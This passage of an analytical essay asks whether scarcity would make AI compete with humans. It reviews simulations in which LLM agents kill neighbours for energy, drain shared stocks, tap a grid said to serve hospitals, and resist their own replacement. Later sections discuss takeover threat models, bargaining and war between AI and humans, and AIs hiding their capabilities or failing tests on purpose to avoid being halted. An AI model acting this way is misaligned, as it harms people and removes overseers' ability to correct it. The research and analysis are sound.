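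Chalmers allowed that machines might decline to build successors, and a machine would have a reason to decline if that step were too dangerous. This limit on its growth would be unusual because nothing that humans own would make the step safer. Gans concludes that such an AI would have to get its resources by voluntary trade, so it couldn't leave people worse off.

The paperclip AI might try to design a successor that hands over whatever it acquires. Gans replies that the successor could never be sure its work was finished, so it would keep gathering power in case it needed more, using resources that the paperclip AI wanted for paperclips. The argument assumes that an AI would be no better than humans at giving another AI the right goal. A machine that solved this problem would have no reason to hold back from building a successor, so Gans's limit protects people only as long as nobody, human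 or machine, knows how to align a more powerful AI. People could also build the power-seeking AI themselves.

Gans also makes an exception for an AI that improves itself directly while keeping its original goal. The limit then disappears, and the AI may again take everything. But Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that keeping the goal might be difficult. They prove that if a program can rewrite all its own code, nothing in that code can guarantee that a safety rule will survive. The same reasoning applies to a rule about paperclips. They also show that no general procedure can tell whether a change will be an improvement. A machine that cared about its goal might therefore avoid large changes to itself as carefully as it avoided building a stronger successor.

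A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible could still make exact copies of itself. The copies would share that goal, so they would pose much less of a threat to it. The machine might stop becoming more capable but keep growing physically, and each copy would need its own chips and electricity.

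## What AI agents do when resources run short

Gans's paperclip AI is hypothetical, but researchers can observe how existing AI agents behave in a simulated world where energy runs short. These agents are language models that choose an action at each turn. They are far weaker than the machine in the argument from scarcity, and an agent that "dies" only disappears from the simulation. Still, such experiments can show whether current systems fight, share or ration.

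### A world where energy runs out

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) adapted Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple programs compete for resources on a grid. Their grid has 30 × 30 squares. An agent uses two units of energy to move and one to stay put. It gains 50 by stepping onto an energy source, and it can use 150 to create another agent. It can also give energy to a neighbour, or kill the neighbour and take its energy. An agent that runs out of energy dies.

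The instructions set out these rules without telling the agents to survive, but the wording isn't neutral. Agents without energy "die", they can "attack and kill" others, and at every step they are asked for their "thoughts and feelings". Masumori and Ikegami saw similar behaviour in preliminary tests that used "attack" or "attack and eliminate" instead, so the word "kill" doesn't fully explain it.

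When energy was plentiful, the agents reproduced although nobody had told them to. In a longer simulation, up to 60 agents lived together for 1,000 steps. GPT-4o's agents shared often and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1-mini's kept trying to reproduce and rarely shared. Only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents attacked others. Once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit, GPT-4.1-mini's agents settled near the energy sources, but GPT-4o's kept exploring.

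To test extreme scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. Each agent could last about 20 steps by staying still. Killing the other could extend that by at most 20 steps, but the killer would still die unless energy arrived from outside. Masumori and Ikegami don't state the number of trials, but their percentages and standard deviations are consistent with six trials for each model and condition.

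By that count, GPT-4o attacked in five of its six trials, and the two Gemini models attacked in three each. One agent sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in five trials.

Six trials are too few to rank the models. A model that attacks in a quarter of trials would still have an 18% chance of never attacking in six. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is also unclear how much scarcity increased the violence, because the paper gives no overall attack rates for the simulation with plenty of energy, and that simulation had far more agents.

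### A task that leads through poison

In another test, the agents had to go north and collect treasure within 20 steps. On a safe route, seven of the eight models always obeyed, and GPT-4o-mini obeyed half the time. In the dangerous version, the instructions warned that the agent would have to cross a poison area and would "die soon" if it stepped on the poison. The table shows the results of both tests as counts out of six.

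| Model | Attacked when energy ran out | Shared when energy ran out | Obeyed when the route was poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 5 |

Refusing to cross the poison does not necessarily show a survival instinct. An agent that cared only about its task, like Omohundro's chess robot, would need to stay alive to complete it. The models that always obeyed got only about half as far north as they did on the safe route, which suggests the poison killed them before they reached the treasure.

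If each model had a general wish to survive, the models most willing to kill should be the least willing to die for treasure. GPT-4o fits this pattern. But Gemini 2.5 Pro killed in half its trials and walked into the poison every time, while Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its energy away and usually refused the poison. The results look more like reactions to particular situations than signs of a general wish to survive.

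### Shared stocks that can collapse

Agents can also compete without attacking anyone, by taking too much from a common supply. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulation called GovSim, in which five agents fish in the same lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever the agents leave doubles each month up to that limit. If they catch 50 tons a month, the stock recovers fully every time. If they catch 60, it falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and in the third month they can take everything left.

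Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on this lake and two similar problems. The best, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for all 12 months in 53% of runs, while several smaller models always used it up in the first month. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, confirmed that large models could sustain the fish. Smaller ones failed unless they were told what would happen if everyone took too much. In mixed groups, a stronger model could lead a weaker one to take less. Poor foresight therefore seems to be a major cause of these early collapses.

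Newer models do well when there is enough, but can still fail when supplies are tight. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) ran 180 simulations with GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3. In each, four copies of a model shared an energy store, and each copy was told to keep its own electricity supply going. Together they needed 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) from the store each round, and the store refilled fastest when half full. When its maximum refill was at least 11 kWh a round, all three models kept it from running out. When the maximum was 9.2 kWh or less, they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs at the standard reasoning setting.

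The agents could have avoided this quite easily. The store started half full, so together they needed to save 1.8 kWh a round, or about 5% of each agent's nightly electricity use, before allowing for wear on the store. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculate that even selfish agents would have preserved the store if they had valued later rounds enough. The agents couldn't talk to one another, which may have made restraint harder. When the models reasoned for longer, Gemini did much better but GPT and Grok did not.

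This weakens the assumption that agents compete only when sharing can't leave enough for everyone. In this case, a small sacrifice would have left nearly enough, but the agents didn't make it and created a much worse shortage.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a version of the lake scenario where there sometimes weren't enough fish for everyone. The agents could write and vote on binding laws. Each of the five agents needed seven fish a round, and any agent that fell short and had no savings left was permanently eliminated.

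When the lake could feed every agent, none starved during the 12 rounds in 75% of runs with laws and 52.5% of runs without them. This difference is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In the harshest version, the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 fish a round, enough to feed four agents. Even with laws, only one group in 40 got through that version without anyone starving. The agents often proposed expelling someone, but nearly always voted the proposal down.

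A reserve helped much more than the power to make laws. When Rehm gave each group a treasury of 100 units at the start, 11 of 40 groups avoided starvation, 10 of them with all five members still present. The agents still had to pass a law to share out the reserve. Eleven groups also avoided starvation when the agents reasoned for longer, but all of them did so by removing members.

### Competing with programs or with people

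In all these experiments, the agents compete with other programs, usually copies of the same model. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) adds people to the scenario. Four agents each use one unit of power a turn and try to last 13 turns. They can draw power from a shared battery or from a forbidden grid that, according to their instructions, supplies hospitals and homes.

The 11 models behaved very differently across 570 runs. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never tapped the grid, while the four agents running Qwen 2.5 72B tapped it about 31 times a run when power was short. The Qwen agents still tapped it about 20 times a run when every agent started with enough power to survive, so shortage made their behaviour worse but was not its main cause. Shortage significantly changed the behaviour of five of the 11 models. Even when power was short, all four agents could have survived by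 sharing the battery equally.

The hospitals and homes exist only as a warning in the instructions, so nobody in them can bargain, hide their power supply or switch the agents off. The experiment tests whether a model will break a rule that protects people. That is relevant to the argument from scarcity, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen if people could respond.

### Acting out a story

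A more basic objection is that the agents may be playing a role. They learned from human writing, which contains many stories about starving castaways and machines that refuse to die. Telling a model that it will die, and that it can kill its neighbour for energy, may prompt it to continue such a story. Masumori and Ikegami also trace the behaviour to human writing, but they think the models absorbed survival habits from it.

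*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) provides direct evidence that stories about AI can influence a model. Researchers added documents about misaligned AIs to a model's training text, where they made up about 1% of the total. The model's rate of misaligned answers on one set of questions rose from 45% to 51%. Removing discussions of AI from the training text lowered the rate. The effect of the added stories was modest, and the test measured answers to questions, not what an agent does when its energy runs out.

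The agents' explanations can't establish why they attack. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that models' descriptions of their own traits do not reliably predict their behaviour, which seems to depend more on the instructions and the setting. An agent that writes "I need energy to survive" may be giving its reason for attacking or producing text that fits the scenario.

Role-play could still do damage. If an agent in charge of a power supply hoards electricity while acting out a story, people lose power whether or not the agent wants to survive. Whether it is playing a role or has a stable preference for survival matters mainly for predicting what it will do elsewhere, since a stable preference should carry over to new situations and a role may not.

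The agents may also recognise that they are in a test. To check how much this mattered, Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence telling them that they were players in a simulation game. Out of six trials in each condition, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from three to none, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked in three. Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's change as a sign that its earlier attacks came from a real survival instinct, but a model might also behave better when it suspects that someone is checking its behaviour. With so few trials, a difference as large as GPT-4o's would arise by chance about 8% of the time even if the added sentence had no effect.

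*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls for studies of how well such simulations match real deployments. Without such studies, it is hard to know whether a model that recognises a test would behave better or worse in deployment.

Tests of whether models resist being switched off raise similar doubts. *Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found large differences between models. Researchers also disagree about whether models in some earlier cases wanted to survive or were only confused by conflicting instructions.

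### Telling a role from a preference

To tell whether a model is playing a role or has a stable preference for protecting itself, researchers would need to change its assigned role, the wording and the setting while keeping the facts the same. If the model protected itself only when the instructions cast it as a desperate survivor, that would suggest it was playing a role. If it did so across unrelated tasks, even when survival didn't help with the task and nobody mentioned death, a stable preference would be more likely.

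Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) used part of this design in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They asked 23 models whether a company should replace its AI system with one that scored slightly better. Each model judged the same 1,000 cases twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as the proposed replacement. GPT-5.2 reversed its advice in its own favour in 61% of cases, arguing against the switch in the first role and for it in the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 3.5%.

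Swapping the roles shows that a model's advice depends on more than the test scores. But a model that sides with whichever system it is told to be may be acting like a barrister, who argues for a client without sharing the client's interests. The bias also shrank when the instructions described the new system as a continuation of the old one, so it depends partly on what the model treats as itself.

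Rehm's voting experiment comes closer to the full design. Rehm asked models to vote 5,760 times on one law that would expel a named agent, varying how scarce the fish were, whom the law would expel and what a short added note said. With no note, agents accepted their own removal 4% of the time when fish were plentiful and 34% when there weren't enough for everyone. In that worst shortage, a note about duty to the community raised acceptance to 91%, while a note about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%.

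Rehm concludes that there is "almost no stable disposition to discover". When no note tells the agents what to value, they are somewhat reluctant to accept removal, but one sentence can largely overcome that reluctance. These results come from one law in one simulated fishery, and Rehm didn't test whether the same models would protect themselves in unrelated tasks.

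## Whether resources in space remove the reason to compete

The agents in those experiments had only one lake or one battery. A capable machine could draw on the whole solar system, and might find so much energy and metal there that it had little use for what humans need. How much this would help humans depends on how much the machine's needs overlap with theirs.

### How much overlap humans could survive

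Two populations that share a habitat compete only if one uses up something that limits the other. Herons and deer may drink from the same lake, but if neither runs short of water, more deer won't mean fewer herons.

Ecologists describe this with the Lotka–Volterra equations. For humans living alongside machines, one of the equations is

dH/dt = r × H × (1 − (H + aM)/K₁)

Here H is the number of humans and M the number of machines, both in billions. K₁ is the number of humans Earth could support without any machines, and r is how fast humans multiply when they have plenty of room. The overlap, a, measures how much of one person's place each machine takes up. If a is 0.05, twenty machines use as much of what limits humans as one more person would. The human population stops changing when

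H = K₁ − aM

Suppose K₁ is 10, and the machines grow to a ceiling of 100 whatever humans do. An overlap of 0.05 then leaves 5 billion humans. With an overlap of 0.2, the formula gives a negative number, which means humans die out. The table shows how many billions of humans remain at other ceilings.

| Overlap | Machine ceiling 50 | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 200 | Ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
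| 0.01 | 9.5 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 7.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this model, a higher limit on machine growth is worse for humans, and machines with no limit would displace humans at any overlap above zero. In the argument from scarcity, by contrast, machines compete with humans because machine growth has a limit.

But that assumes each new machine takes as much from humans as the last one did, and a machine in the asteroid belt uses no farmland. Space helps humans only if it limits the number of machines on Earth. For example, if 40 billion machines stay on Earth with an overlap of 0.05, humans level off at 8 billion, whether there are another 60 billion machines in space or 60 trillion.

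These numbers are invented, and the model assumes that humans do nothing while their population falls. The overlap can also be negative, which means each machine makes room for more people. At an overlap of −0.02, the 100 billion machines would raise the human population to 12 billion. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* points to such relationships in nature, called mutualism, as one way that humans and artificial general intelligence could coexist.

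### Which needs overlap

Land is the most obvious resource humans and machines could compete for, since a field can't hold both wheat and a data centre. Energy is another, because people need it for farming, heating and transport, and machines need it for everything they do. Humans also need a cool climate, and waste heat from machines could warm it.

Other needs hardly overlap. Machines don't eat or breathe, and people can live without advanced chips or very pure silicon. However, something that only people need can still cause conflict if machines would be better off without it. Oxygen rusts steel, for example, so a machine might prefer an atmosphere that had none.

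Most of what machines need is also available in places where humans can't live. Sunlight is stronger and steadier in orbit than on the ground, and asteroids contain metal that could be mined without taking land from anyone. Competing with humans for resources is therefore partly a choice, since a machine could get the same energy without taking it from people.

### The case that machines would leave

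In his 2017 *Scientific American* essay "Falling Walls", Schmidhuber predicts that most AIs will be more interested in space than in life on Earth, though some will stay fascinated by life at least until they fully understand it. He writes that space is hostile to humans but friendly to suitable robots, and that it has far more resources than the thin layer of life on Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He expects self-replicating robot factories to start in the asteroid belt, transform the solar system, and spread through the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years.

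The resources in space are a good reason to expect most machine activity to happen away from Earth, but a weaker reason to expect Earth to survive, because Earth is part of the solar system that the factories would transform. The machines would also lose interest in living things once they understood them.

In the interview with BCG, Schmidhuber supports his comparison between humans and ants by noting that ants still far outnumber people. Orangutans interest people much more than ants do, but they need land that people want and have lost much of their forest to palm oil plantations. How much an animal's needs overlap with people's predicts both outcomes better than how much the animal interests people.

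Schmidhuber is less reassuring in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*. He says that many users will give self-improving AIs goals that partly conflict with human goals, and that physics and the supply of resources will determine which of these AIs multiply. If so, machines could compete with humans even if most of them preferred space, because the few that preferred Earth could multiply here after the others had left.

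In a 2024 addition to the thread *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Barnett (2020) argued that AIs whose goals differ from ours would probably join society instead of overthrowing it. They would seek legal rights, take jobs and trade their labour for property. People could gain too, since trade and specialisation increase total wealth.

Barnett gives the economic reasoning in comments on Leong's (2024) *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, which introduces a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung. War usually uses up more resources than trade, and it destroys some of what the winner hoped to gain. Barnett adds that this holds even if the two sides share no values, because standard economic models already assume that strangers don't care about one another. He also distinguishes a future in which humans are poor and oppressed from one in which they receive less than 1%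 of the world's income but live well.

Resources in space strengthen Barnett's case in two ways. They make Earth's resources a smaller prize, so even a war with few losses may not be worth fighting, and they make 1% of all income a much larger sum. But the case covers only deliberate attacks. A machine could warm the planet as a side effect of its other activities without starting a war, and it may not notice any loss.

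### Why an indifferent machine might still take Earth's sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky replies to the idea that space is big enough for everyone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, published the piece. If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with collectors, Earth would go dark and freeze unless the machine left a gap for it. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so the gap would reduce the machine's energy supply by less than a billionth.

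Yudkowsky gets the $77 that a billionaire does not hand over by taking the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Even if Arnault gave away his whole fortune at random in $77 portions, he would run out after about two billion gifts, and there are many more possible gifts than that. So his wealth alone is no reason to expect him to make any particular gift.

Yudkowsky then argues that human survival would depend on what the machine wants, and that the size of the solar system would make little difference. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone's body going. That is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, though growing the food would take much more. A machine that cared about people could therefore provide for them even in a tiny solar system. If it didn't care, it would have no reason to provide for them, however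 much energy it had.

One machine that was content with few resources would not remove the risk of competition either. If an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and left people alone, its developers would consider it a failure and build another. Earth would keep its sunlight only if every machine able to surround the Sun chose not to, or if the others stopped any that tried.

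### How small the cost is

Yudkowsky is right that a machine wouldn't give something up just because it would lose little by doing so. But the less it would lose, the less it would have to care about humans to do it. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, and a machine whose income grew at 15% a year would add that fraction to its income in about a tenth of a second. If it left Earth its sunlight, it would always be about a tenth of a second behind where it would otherwise have been, so even a very slight concern for humans could be reason enough.

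Keeping people alive would slow the machine down as it builds its collectors. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, estimates that the delay to industrial expansion would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year. Greenblatt estimates that the AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach.

A rough calculation supports this. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. A probe that left today at almost the speed of light could reach places now up to about 16 billion light years away. Leaving a month later would shrink the volume within reach by only about 15 parts in a trillion.

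The same month's delay would matter much more to a machine that is still growing. If it grows 15% a year, the delay leaves it with about 1.2% less at any given time. A patient machine with no rivals could ignore this, because it would have the same amount a month later, but a machine racing others for the same asteroids might never catch up.

Greenblatt names impatience and races between AIs as two reasons why an AI's slight concern for people might not be enough to keep them alive. A third is neglect. Large human organisations are bad at carrying out tiny, cheap tasks unrelated to their main work, and an AI might likewise care a little about people's survival but never act on it.

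### Earth first, and perhaps last

The tenth of a second and the billionth both apply to a machine that already controls the Sun's output or expects to. Until it can leave Earth, the machine has almost no resources beyond Earth's. It would need Earth's mines, factories and power stations to build its first rockets, and it would probably use whatever was easiest to reach.

Plants and animals would be valuable fuel for a machine early in its growth, but almost worthless once it could collect most of the Sun's energy. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares recalls from an old calculation that burning a square metre of living matter yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. If that held for all of Earth's land, burning everything alive on it would power today's world economy for about 70 years. A machine with the Sun's whole output would collect that much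 energy in about a ten-thousandth of a second. It would gain almost nothing by burning Earth's life, although an indifferent machine might do so anyway.

The early period might be long. Suppose a machine lands a 100-tonne factory on an asteroid, and the factory and its copies double their total mass every year. Humanity's buildings, roads and machines weigh roughly a trillion tonnes. The factories in space would need about 33 years to match that, and until then most of the machinery within reach would still be on Earth. They would need about 54 years to use up the asteroid belt. A patient machine could launch the factory and wait, using very little of what people need, but one in a hurry would keep building on Earth as well.

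The timing of the move into space greatly affects how much energy use on Earth would rise. If it grew by 15% a year for 20 years and all further growth then took place in space, it would level off at about 16 times today's level. If the move came after 40 years, the figure would be about 270 times, and the waste heat alone would warm the planet by about 3 K.

The economist Noah Smith suggests speeding up the development of space so that humans and AIs compete less for scarce resources, according to Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025). This changes the constraints on an AI instead of its goals, so it could help even if alignment fails. However, cheap rockets would reduce the pressure on Earth only if machines grew in space instead, and an insatiable machine would have reason to grow in both places.

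Smith also notes that people in rich societies have shifted their spending from goods to services, which use fewer natural resources. A growing machine might not follow that pattern, since the service it consumes most is computing, which takes electricity and chips.

Earth could come under pressure again much later. It has only about 0.0003% of the solar system's mass, but nearly all the rest is hydrogen and helium in the Sun. Earth accounts for about half the mass of the four rocky planets, and the asteroid belt has less than a two-thousandth as much material as Earth. A machine that wanted rock and metal could mine the asteroids easily but would soon exhaust them. Earth's gravity makes its material harder to remove, so the machine would leave it until near the end. But with perfect efficiency, about a week of the Sun's energy output would be enough to take the whole planet apart. A machine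 that had left Earth alone because it was too hard to mine could return once mining it became easier.

### Slight kindness

A machine's concern for humans would protect them in both periods if it was strong enough. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that a machine would probably have at least a little. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend more than that on protecting the environment, honouring gods they doubt exist and treating fictional characters well. He doesn't know of any plausible account of AI psychology that rules out such small concerns.

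*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* includes the similar claim that humans would give much more than a millionth of their resources to protecting the wishes of whatever weak agents existed. It concedes that cows get only a small fraction of that. People who care slightly about cows also eat them, so slight concern protects the weak only when nobody has a stronger use for them or their land.

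A machine that cares slightly about humans may also set aside nothing for them. *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring"* argues that caring slightly about something doesn't have to mean giving it a small share of resources. Someone who cares a great deal about one charity and a little about another may do best by their own standards by giving everything to the first. The reply is that human survival is a single item that needs few resources. Even people who mostly try to maximise the total good probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

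A reader's comment on the notes by Redwood Research gives a numerical example. Suppose a machine loses 1 point for each living person it kills, gains 10 points for each star it gives to humans, and gains 1,000 points for each star it keeps. Killing 8 billion people would lose it as many points as giving up 8 million stars, so it would slow its expansion to keep them alive, but it would never give them a star. This machine fits both positions, because its concern for people is enough to save them but gets them almost nothing else.

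Such a machine might save humans without preserving life as they know it. Greenblatt points out that it could boil the oceans and keep humans in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software, which might take only about a trillionth of its resources. Soares thinks it moderately likely that a machine would care a little about something resembling humans, but suspects that it would then build an improved imitation. He also thinks that making a machine care even slightly about real people is almost as hard as fully aligning it.

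Estimates differ widely. Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, there would be about an 85% chance that they had at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 70% chance that the motive existed and was enough, after allowing for the ways it could fail. The reader who proposed the points system puts the chance of even slight concern for people at no more than 10% to 15%. Nobody has examined a machine of this kind, so both people's estimates are judgements about what training tends to produce.

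Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, doubts a different part of Greenblatt's account, because humans would fight back. An industrial expansion could therefore kill them incidentally only if they had lost nearly all their power almost at once, so Levin expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. This weakens the comparison with ants, since people would see the factories spreading, while ants can't tell that a car park is planned. A machine would have to take human resistance into account while it still depended on Earth.

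### A machine that may be under observation

A machine that cared nothing for people might still spare them if it thought it might be living in a simulation, a computer-generated world whose more powerful makers want to see how it treats the weak. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces this idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted online in 2007. The idea reappeared in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* under the name "anthropic capture".

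Suppose half of all civilisations keep control of their machines, and each of those civilisations later simulates two machines that believe they have escaped. For every machine that has escaped, two are in simulated tests. A machine that couldn't tell the difference would have to put its chance of being in a test at two-thirds.

The chance could be far smaller and still matter. *Alignment by default* stresses that even a low probability of being in a simulation might be reason enough to spare humans, because doing so takes so few resources. If leaving Earth its sunlight takes 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the machine's resources and the chance of a reward is one in a million, the reward needs to be worth only about 0.05% of those resources to justify doing so.

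The machine doesn't know what the observers want, which weakens this argument. They might reward it for sparing humans, for removing them, or for building as many factories as possible. If it considers the first two equally likely, the two incentives cancel out and it still wants the sunlight. A machine might also care only about the real world, or refuse on principle to let imagined observers influence it. Soares has argued that this kind of reasoning won't save humanity.

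The observers might instead be real aliens or other machines. A machine that expects to meet them could spare humans to show that it is safe to deal with, or because someone might pay for the humans. Greenblatt lists this as one possible source of a small motive to keep humans alive. But the same reader points out that the aliens would have to care about these particular humans. If a trillion other happy beings would please the aliens just as much, the machine could offer those instead.

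## Whether shortage leads to a fight or a bargain

A machine that needs energy or land that humans are using, and doesn't care enough about humans to leave it to them, could still bargain for it. Fighting over a power station may destroy it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) treats the fact that people fight despite such losses as the central puzzle about war. Both sides know in advance that a war will destroy some of what they want, so they would both do better to agree on a division first.

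### A division that suits both sides

Suppose a machine and humans both want the same 100 units of energy. If they fight, the machine has a 70% chance of winning all of it, and each side loses the equivalent of 10 units in the war. The machine can expect 70 − 10 = 60 units from fighting, and humans can expect 30 − 10 = 20. These are their disagreement points, what each can expect if bargaining fails. They add up to 80, so war destroys the equivalent of 20 units. Any division that gives the machine between 60 and 80 units is better for both sides than war.

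The range runs from the machine's expected winnings minus what it would use up in fighting (70 − 10) to its expected winnings plus what the humans would use up (70 + 10), so its width is the total both sides would use up, or 20 units. A bargain in this range need not be fair. The machine gets at least 60 units because it could probably take everything by force.

A shortage doesn't remove this range as long as war would damage at least one side. If the supply falls to 50 units, the machine can expect 35 − 10 = 25 from fighting and humans can expect 15 − 10 = 5, so any division that gives the machine between 25 and 45 still avoids war. A shortage may also make each unit more valuable, which would narrow the range. If each unit matters twice as much, the same damage is equivalent to only 5 units for each side, and the range becomes 30 to 40.

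Fearon's result assumes that there is a true probability that each side would win, that neither side enjoys taking risks, and that the two sides can divide what they are fighting over in any proportion. Energy and land are easy to divide, but survival isn't. Suppose humans need 45 of the original 100 units to stay alive. The machine won't accept less than 60, so peace leaves humans with at most 40 and they all die. War gives them a 30% chance of surviving, so they fight. The fourth step of the argument from scarcity describes this case, in which neither sharing nor trade leaves enough for both.

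Even then, war isn't the best option for either side. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that the two sides could draw lots instead. A draw that gave the machine a 70% chance of everything would have the same odds as the war and destroy nothing. Fearon reports that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. But if humans lost the draw, they would have no reason to accept the result, since fighting would still give them a 30% chance of survival. Shortage therefore makes the agreement harder to keep, but it leads to war only if nobody can make the loser keep it.

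### When the two sides disagree about who would win

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational opponents fail to reach a bargain that would suit them both. They may disagree about who would win, or be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies both reasons to AIs that are roughly as powerful as humans, can reason strategically and have goals that conflict with human goals. He adds that humans and these AIs would lack the recognisable limits that help to stop wars from escalating.

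In the example, suppose the machine thinks its chance of winning is 80%, while humans think theirs is 50%. The machine wants at least 70 units and humans want at least 40, so 100 units can't satisfy both. If humans instead put their chance at 35%, they would settle for 25 units, which leaves 5 to bargain over. A bargain becomes impossible only when the two estimates add up to more than 120%.

Goldstein expects large disagreements because an AI's strength is unusually hard to judge. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war. Nobody has fought such a war, the weapons might be mostly digital, and an AI that behaves predictably in tests may do something surprising elsewhere. Uncertainty alone wouldn't make the two sides disagree, but AIs and humans may also analyse the same evidence differently, and people who assume that AIs will always be docile may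 think humans are certain to win.

Fearon explains why the two sides often can't settle the question by showing each other what they can do. Each side can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength, so neither can trust the other's claims. Proving an advantage can also destroy it. A machine that demonstrated a way into a power grid's control system would prompt engineers to fix the flaw.

A machine may gain by looking weak. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models humans who would halt a highly capable AI if they recognised one. In the model, if such AIs are fairly rare, and hiding takes little effort and usually works, every highly capable AI that values continuing to run will hide its ability. Aligned AIs would hide too, so hiding isn't evidence of bad intentions. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt an AI on its capability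 alone.

Goldstein proposes to reduce misjudgments of strength through better capability tests, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games that involve AI. Mohseni's result suggests the research matters more than the tests, because a machine can deliberately fail a test.

### A machine that will be stronger next year

Humans and a machine might agree on the odds of winning a war and still fight if those odds are about to change. Suppose both know that the machine has a 70% chance of winning this year and will have a 95% chance next year. Humans can expect 20 units from a war now, which would settle the matter for good. If they wait, the machine will expect 95 − 10 = 85 units from a war and won't accept less. That leaves humans with at most 15, so they do better to fight now.

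The machine would promise the humans 25 units, since keeping 75 is better for it than the 60 it can expect from a war this year. But next year nobody could hold it to the promise. Fearon stresses that the weakening side may fight even if it doesn't fear an attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. In 1914, for instance, German and Austrian leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making.

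Powell's general condition for this kind of failure is that no bargain can hold if what one side could expect to get from fighting will rise in a single step by more than peace saves. Here peace saves 20 units, and what the machine could expect to get from fighting rises by 25. If its chance of winning rose only to 85%, the increase would be 15 and a bargain would be possible.

Whether humans would accept that bargain depends on who gets the 20 units next year. The table shows how many units humans would receive then. They can expect 20 from a war this year, so they have a reason to fight now wherever the table shows fewer than 20.

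| Machine's chance of winning next year | Humans get all the savings from peace | The two sides split the savings | Machine gets all the savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (no change) | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| 75% | 35 | 25 | 15 |
| 85% | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| 95% | 15 | 5 | 0 |

The table leaves out the energy available this year, which the machine could hand over to avoid war. If this year's energy made up 10 of the 100 units, handing over all of it would be enough to prevent war in only the most favourable of the three cases in the bottom row.

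The top row describes a machine that has reached its ceiling. It gains no new strength to use in renegotiating, so a deal that suits both sides this year will still suit them next year. Goldstein quotes the political scientist Jack Levy, who wrote in 1987 that the motive for preventive war is much weaker if "the challenger's potential for growth is limited". A ceiling therefore makes the machine's promises easier to believe, even though, in the argument from scarcity, it is the cause of the trouble. A machine that keeps growing gives humans more reason to attack early.

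A ceiling has this effect only if humans know about it, and they can't detect a distant one from growth data. The ceiling also has to limit the machine's strength relative to humans. A machine that had stopped getting cleverer could still become stronger by building more copies of itself.

### Capping growth on purpose

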